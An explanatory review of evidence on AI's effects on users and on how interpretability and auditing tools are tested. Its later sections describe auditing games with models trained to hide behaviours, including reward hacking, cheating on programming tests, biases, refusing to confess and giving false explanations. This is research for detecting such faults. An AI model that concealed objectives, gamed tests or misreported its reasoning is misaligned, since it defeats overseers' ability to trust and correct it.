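Someone has to know which of the AI's answers were right to weigh the mistakes users accepted against the right answers they rejected. Workplaces often have no record of the right answers, so an organisation may ask its staff whether the AI helps. Staff can answer accurately only by comparing what they did with what they would have done without AI, which they never saw.

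### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

In early 2025, the nonprofit METR compared software developers' beliefs about their own results with measured times (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

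In the trial, tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, the developers forecast on average that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts who read a description of the trial were further off, with economists forecasting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if AI added only 2% to the developers' time, their belief that it had saved them 20% would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. The trial is therefore better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect than of how much it slowed them down.

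The developers recorded their own times, so their beliefs could have influenced the measurements. But people who think AI is saving them time seem more likely to record too little time for AI tasks than too much, which would hide a slowdown. Becker and colleagues also found similar results with other outcome measures.

The developers misjudged how AI affected the time they took, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for each task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

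One possible reason is that developers mistook ease for speed, though the trial can't confirm this. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible.

The developers' mistaken belief may also have contributed to the slowdown. They were free to work without AI whenever they didn't expect it to help. If they had judged its usefulness correctly and cared only about speed, having the option to use it should not have slowed them down.

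### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from developers using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects they knew very well. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, but that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

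The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

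In an extreme case, AI might cut the time needed for half of a developer's tasks by 60% and save no time on the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks where AI saves no time, the trial will show no benefit.

METR's reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgment. But a developer who expects AI to save 18 hours would have to be very wrong for it to save no time.

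Other developers declined to participate, possibly partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

### What surveys can still show

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

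METR had expected this kind of difference, because people use AI for tasks they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with. A researcher may save a lot of time by having AI build an interactive dashboard, but gain little if the project didn't need one.

People's answers to the different questions were broadly consistent, but that doesn't mean they were accurate. Seven people put the increase in value at 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

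Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way. This doesn't directly contradict the slowdown, since the survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time. But a further survey couldn't show which result better describes a given workplace.

METR still recommends surveys to AI companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research. Surveys are cheap and can cover many kinds of work that are hard to study in a trial. METR suggests asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff. Managers may have a better view of the finished work, but they don't see what their team would have achieved without AI either.

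### Overestimating one's score

A test with known answers shows more exactly how wrong people are about their own results. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 law-school logic problems to solve with ChatGPT, then asked how many they thought they had got right. The first study analysed 246 people. The second analysed 452, some of whom worked without AI, and promised a bonus for accurate estimates:

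| | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study, with AI** | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| **Second study, with AI** | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| **Second study, without AI** | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

The AI clearly helped people in the second study, where those who used it solved 3.6 more problems than those who didn't. In the first study, people with AI solved about 3.5 more than an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without it and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people who used it.

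Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI use leads people to overestimate their performance. The second study doesn't support this, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. The comparison is imperfect because the analysis left out 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

Unlike the developers, these users were right that the AI helped them, and they also had a reasonable idea of how much. In the first study, people thought they would have scored 11.6 without AI, so they credited it with 4.9 points, more than the real gain of about 3.5. In the second, the two groups' average estimates differed by 3.5 points, almost exactly the real difference.

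Self-reports can therefore be roughly right, but an organisation can't tell from them alone whether its staff resemble these test-takers or METR's developers. People also expect to do better with a sham AI, so a difference between two groups' estimates doesn't prove real help.

People's confidence in an individual answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. On the measure Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 50%, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it.

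Knowing about AI did not seem to make people better judges of their own scores. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was only about 0.2 in both studies, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. People with a high opinion of themselves may simply have rated both their understanding and their scores highly.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

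*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

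These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received recommendations without planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

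The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still mislead trained doctors when they are free to ignore it. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. It also had no group without AI, so we don't know whether doctors given the flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing what happens to their patients. Each of 105 doctors decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

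The doctors generally continued to trust the labels, and experience could mislead them. For example, if a doctor treats 20 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 10 of the 30 others, on average 16 patients in the first group and 11 in the second will recover, so the labels will seem right. To discover the mistake, the doctor would have to compare patients who received the same treatment.

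In a second experiment, the doctors also failed to notice that the drug did nothing. Vinas told DHInsights that patients had recovered equally often with and without it. Doctors who treat most of their patients see many recoveries after treatment and have few untreated patients for comparison. People who use AI for nearly all their work likewise have little unaided work for comparison. Real doctors, however, would know more about their patients than a label and an outcome, which might help them notice a mistake.

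Users sometimes give bad advice lower ratings. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tended to rate a language model's biased responses less favourably. Yet after reading these responses, they often failed to improve their diagnoses or made them worse, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimates are very imprecise, so the size of both effects is highly uncertain.

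### What conversation logs leave out

Researchers can also observe what users do instead of asking them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. In about three quarters of cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

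Biswas and Lin count a reply as "accepting" if the user just carries on, so the other 71.3% may include replies from users who opened a source, searched elsewhere or already knew the answer. The logs record none of this. A language model labelled the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but no one measured how many such replies it had missed.

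Researchers can roughly tell from logs whether a user accepted a reply (the column in the acceptance table), but not whether the reply was correct (the row). If users question fewer answers after an update, the answers may have improved or the users may have become complacent. Checking a random sample of the answers for correctness would partly solve this. Researchers would still need an experiment to find out how users would have done without the chatbot.

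Logs are more useful for showing what evidence users receive. About 32% of the answers in this study referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The true gap could be smaller, because the software that detected these references sometimes made mistakes and the saved records may have lost some links. Still, the logs suggest that users often see a claim of support without an easy way to check it.

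Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" may achieve little as a check, because the user is asking the same chatbot that gave the answer. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used it to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot defended its errors when people questioned it. In the ranking task, one group of nine people hesitated and asked follow-up questions, but then adopted its answers anyway. A researcher who read the logs without knowing about the errors might have thought these users were careful.

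Other behaviour was a better clue to how much people relied on the errors. When planning the trip, people who kept more of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, while those who kept fewer did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary and trip tasks, some people who relied less on the errors also began by reading the task carefully.

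These clues are tentative. Software sorted short stretches of activity into 154 groups, but Liu and colleagues clearly linked only 18 of them to high or low over-reliance, and some of the patterns are based on fewer than ten people. The study also used a chatbot deliberately set up to give wrong information. Quickly pasting a paragraph with a false museum price is over-reliance, but the same recorded clicks may reflect a sensible way to save time when the price is right.

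## Random baselines for interpretability methods

In the placebo experiments, people received fake help. Researchers can run a similar check on an interpretability method by applying it to a model with random weights. If the results look as convincing as those from a trained model, then convincing results are not evidence that the method has found something a model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. If researchers test 10,000 spots at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass even if none of them responds to the photographs.

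The paper gives a similar example from AI. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something, such as a positive opinion, from a model's internal activity. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance even though the language model had random weights. Different words still produce different activity in a random network, so the probe can presumably learn to spot words like "awful" without the model having learned anything about opinions.

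### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. They then compared the original heatmaps, which are meant to show the parts of a photograph that influenced the network's output, with those from the randomised network. A heatmap that stays the same after all the weights are replaced can't have been showing what the network learned.

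A second test used networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but were no more accurate than chance on new pictures. A heatmap that reflects how pictures relate to their correct labels should look different for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Plain gradients measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while Grad-CAM works on larger regions. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed when the weights became random.

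With other methods, the effect of randomizing the network was easy to miss by eye. The Integrated Gradients map, for example, still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomized, but it no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The outline remains because this method in effect multiplies the gradient by the image itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the heatmap can highlight only the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produces pictures much like some of these heatmaps. A person who sees the bird highlighted may conclude that the network relied on the bird.

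Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did, but the pattern would explain nothing about the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers now apply similar checks to sparse autoencoders, which try to split a language model's activity into meaningful parts. At each layer, a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In Google's Gemma-2-2B the list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder assumes that the list is really a sum of a few features from a much larger set. It works in three steps:

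1. An encoder turns the list *x* into feature strengths *z*, most of which are zero: *z* = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁). The function *f* sets weak features to zero.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the list from those strengths: *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction, the pattern of numbers that the feature adds.
3. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error and the second is the total strength of the features, so a larger *λ* leaves fewer of them active.

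Some newer designs control the number of active features directly. TopK keeps a fixed number for each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over many tokens.

This training doesn't test whether a feature means anything, so researchers have to check afterwards. Because there are tens of thousands of features, they usually use language models to do this. In a typical procedure, one model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Another model then reads the description and predicts which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of the passages do, so guessing would score 0.5.

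A high score means the description predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature or learned it.

### Interpretable features in random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a description of a feature, they highlighted words in a text and asked a language model whether those words activate the feature.

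On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer models found a clear difference between trained and random ones. The problem therefore seems worse in larger models, which people most want to understand.

The scores do measure something, because they fell almost to chance in a control where Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, a token always enters as the same numbers, so the network's features can still respond consistently to it.

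Structure in a network's input can survive random weights. If the input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, then a layer that multiplies it by random weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The features' directions change, but the same few features are active. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that these may even make the activity sparser. The researchers don't establish which of these two effects explains their results.

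The features of trained and random models did differ in a way that the interpretability score didn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly still responded to one or a few. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it can score as well as one that responds to any mention of a deadline. But a wide spread doesn't prove abstraction, since the features in the noisy control version had it too.

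#### Tests with known concepts do better

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using more measures. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-1B and on the same layer before the model was trained. The autoencoders for the trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability but did much better on most of the other measures.

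One test, sparse probing, found the feature most closely linked to a known concept, such as a profession or a language, and measured how well that feature alone identified matching texts. Another checked whether removing a few features could stop a classifier from using a person's gender to guess their profession.

This is good evidence that some measures can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but part of the gap comes from the models themselves. A probe that used all the raw activity, without a sparse autoencoder, was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The random model scored higher on another measure, which tests whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this score is hard to compare between models because it depends on how well the probes worked initially.

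### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Heap and colleagues made the language model random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model alone and made parts of the sparse autoencoder random instead. The comparison in *SAEBench* therefore doesn't answer their results, which concern a different question: whether a sparse autoencoder has to learn its features to score well. They tested three baselines:

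- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at random values, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

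The main results compare the fully trained version with the best baseline on each measure. The fully trained version scored 0.90 against the baseline's 0.87 on interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 on sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on causal editing. A causal edit changes features to make the model output, for instance, that Paris is in Japan, while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The causal editing score averages success at making the change and at leaving other facts alone.

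No single baseline did this well throughout. These are the average scores over three training runs for the BatchTopK design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully trained** | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| **Soft-frozen decoder** | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| **Frozen decoder** | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| **Frozen encoder** | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

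Variance explained measures how well the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. The frozen decoder came closest to full training on probing but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

The scores also need a realistic baseline. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 for causal editing, because it fails at the first task and succeeds at the second. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than making no change. For probing, Karvonen and colleagues report that the raw numbers in the same layer score 0.65 without a sparse autoencoder. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder therefore added almost nothing, though the frozen decoder achieved more than half of the gain from full training. The scores come from separate experiments in two papers, so this comparison is rough.

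In the other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, a later one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained versions had little success at editing, scoring only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but doing so required little editing success.

#### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder produced the closest matches on interpretability and editing, so the strength of this evidence depends largely on whether that decoder is really a random baseline. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction (because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given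 true feature. It can still learn a partial match, however.

This freedom seems to matter in Korznikov and colleagues' own results. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score was 0.68 and the variance explained was 69%. With completely frozen directions and the same kind of random start, the figures were 0.56 and 43%. They interpret the soft-frozen results as a sign that a sparse autoencoder can do well with almost random directions. The results could also mean that much of what it learns comes from small movements away from random.

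The interpretability result is also less surprising than it sounds. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in both decoder baselines. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the average can't have been much above 0.79. The score therefore distinguished learned patterns of activity from random ones, at least in this comparison.

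#### Are the remaining gaps real?

Korznikov and colleagues compared full training with each frozen version, including some with a different random start, across two designs and three layers. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Saying that the baselines generally matched full training is therefore misleading, though some of the baselines it beat were poor.

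The other comparisons don't show that the versions perform equally well, because each version had only three training runs. The probing scores were 0.72 for full training and 0.69 for the other version. The reported variation implies a 90% confidence interval of about −1 to +7 points for the advantage of full training, so an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would fail.

### Looking for features that researchers planted

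No one has a complete list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each data point combined about 20 active features into a list of 100 numbers. They then trained four sparse autoencoder designs on this data, each set to the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time.

In the more realistic version of the data, some features were active about 6% of the time and others about once in 300,000 cases. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

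Common features account for most of the activity, so a sparse autoencoder can rebuild it fairly well without finding the rare ones. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for something rare, such as a behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances.

Rarity doesn't fully explain why features are missed. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, because it had found a different set of directions that reconstructed the data reasonably well.

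The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features. It can't show what share of features sparse autoencoders miss in real models, where features may be related to one another and may not be simple directions. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on another artificial dataset with related features. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

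### What follows from a failed check

In the first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised paper, they conclude instead that current measures can't establish that a sparse autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and say they are not judging the method itself. Heap and colleagues likewise say that sparse autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

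If a tool's score can't be told apart from a random baseline's, a developer can't use that score to reassure anyone that the tool works. But the tool might still help someone find a real fault, which is why researchers have also tried sparse autoencoders in audits. Similarly, if students get the same marks whether or not they studied, the exam is a poor test, but those who studied may still know more.

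Beating a random baseline is only a first step. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a probe may find information that a model contains but never uses. Two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour may also both fit the evidence and beat the baseline. The paper therefore recommends more specific comparisons, such as randomizing only one part of a network to see whether a finding depends on that part, or using a partly trained model to see when the finding first appears.

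Many of these checks take little compute. If a tool scores higher on the real model than on each of 20 random versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This assumes that, if the tool had found nothing real, the real model would be no more likely than any random version to score highest. A trained model can violate that assumption just because its activity is more orderly, so researchers need random versions that preserve as much of that order as possible.

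## Tests of whether interpretability tools help an investigator

A tool that beats a random baseline has detected something real about a model, but it may not help an investigator. Researchers measure that help, called uplift, by comparing an investigator's results with and without the tool. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by the decisions it makes possible, and should compare it with simpler alternatives such as prompting the model.

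### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two popular tools that chart how much inputs such as age or education raise or lower the prediction. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at 38 in the chart for age. They then asked the data scientists about the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of suspicion or confusion.

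On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Most of the problems they noticed were two that required little from the charts. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve it. Participants missed the four faults in the data itself in 33 of 44 cases. One saw the spike at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

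Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse interpretability tools. But every participant used a tool, so we can't tell whether the charts raised, lowered or had no effect on the number of faults people found.

A follow-up survey of 197 people came closer to a placebo test. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for use. They were clearly less confident that the model itself was reasonable, so the content of the charts made some difference. Across all versions, about two thirds of people rated the model as more ready than not.

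People who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But someone can read a chart correctly and still not ask why earnings should jump at age 38. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

A newer tool for ordinary users shows a similar pattern. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Some also saw a chart of traits the chatbot was likely to show, such as empathy or sycophancy, calculated from the model's internal activity. The chart increased trust but did not change how often people revised their instructions.

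Some of that trust was probably misplaced. Karny and colleagues checked the scores using instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained at least 73% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity. It explained just over half for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to make things up, so the chart was least reliable for some of the traits that matter most for safety.

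*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared a new browser tool for exploring a model's internals with an existing teaching tool. The 61 non-experts in the study found the new tool less mentally demanding, but the comparison of what they had learned was inconclusive.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in place of humans. Because the researchers know what the hidden behaviour is, they can score the investigators' answers instead of asking how much they learned.

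In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with human teams. They had trained a model to exploit the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

This shows that people can find a concealed objective, but with four teams using several techniques, it can't show how much any one tool helped. People also can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Later studies have used AI agents as investigators because researchers can rerun the same agent with a different tool each time.

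### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through invented documents that describe it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

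The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, wrote up to 25,000 tokens in the process, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in all. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
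| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best three are black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside its usual role as an assistant, and the continuation may reveal what it learned in training. The helper model writes many varied prompts for this purpose. Without the helper model, the same three tools succeeded in only 34.5–35.0% of runs.

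Honesty steering tries to make the model confess by adding a pattern to its internal activity, one that distinguishes honest replies from dishonest ones. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

#### Where internal tools helped

Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped with one class of models: those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. Across five such tools, the investigator's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of the five, honesty steering, lowered success by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51%.

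One of these models was biased against regulating AI. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it did so in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, it discovered the bias in 14.

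This is an improvement over chat, but text completion with a helper model did even better, succeeding 86.6% of the time on the whole class. The team had also used six of the 14 models in the class to develop their tools, which may have made the tools look somewhat better than they would on new models.

The benefit didn't extend to the other classes. Internal tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations and received the weaker training against confessing, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average with models that had received the stronger training. A developer who tested the tools only on the easiest class would have had good evidence that they helped there, but would have been wrong to expect the same benefit on the other classes.

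#### Why good evidence may not help

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the outputs contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent barely used a tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without a helper, it never did. Tools could also distract it. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

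The agent could also fail to see what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that output the answers the tests expected without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent, like the data scientists who saw the spike at 38, didn't follow up the clue. It asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

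AuditBench does not test whether an auditor can recognise when a model has no hidden behaviour, which a real auditor also has to do. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses are not penalised as long as one of the ten is right. A tool that made the agent suspicious of everything could therefore score well and be of little use in practice.

### What if the model would have told you anyway?

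In an auditing game, an interpretability tool may seem to help when the investigator could have got the answer by asking the model in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To remove it, they controlled how truthfully models explained themselves.

They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed its own hidden rule, which depended on one to four of the ten. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false explanation that named entirely different information.

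An agent saw 10 of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. It could also see either the model's own explanations or the output of an interpretability tool on the same 10 cases.

#### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help an ideal investigator. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. *X* is a new case, and *Y* is the model's decision on it. If *A* is the best accuracy that any investigator could reach with the evidence in brackets, then

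0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √[½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)]

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's decision for someone who already has the other evidence. For a yes-or-no decision, it ranges from 0 to about 0.69 nats.

A tool can improve on the examples and the explanation only to the extent that it provides information they lack. If the explanation accurately states the whole rule, no uncertainty remains, so *I* is zero and no tool can help. For a tool to add 5 percentage points, *I* must be at least 0.005, because the square root of half of 0.005 is 0.05. An *I* of 0.005 is under 1% of the maximum, so even a little new information could make a noticeable difference, although the bound doesn't guarantee one.

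The limit, like the one in the earlier proof about explanations, applies only to ideal investigators. A real investigator may gain more than the limit allows, but may also do worse with a tool than without it. An ideal investigator wouldn't do worse, because they could always ignore the tool.

#### Which tools improved predictions

| Evidence in addition to the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
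|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| **The model's own explanations** | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| **Gradients** | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| **Relevance patching** | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| **Sparse autoencoder** | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| **Circuit tracing** | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, reading the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradients and a more refined method of the same kind, relevance patching, improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The other internal tools didn't reliably help.

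Gradients estimate how much the decision would change if a piece of information changed, which is close to what the agent needs to know. The other tools mostly showed which information was present. The logit lens, for example, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Whether a piece of information mattered to the decision explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from sparse autoencoders and the logit lens.

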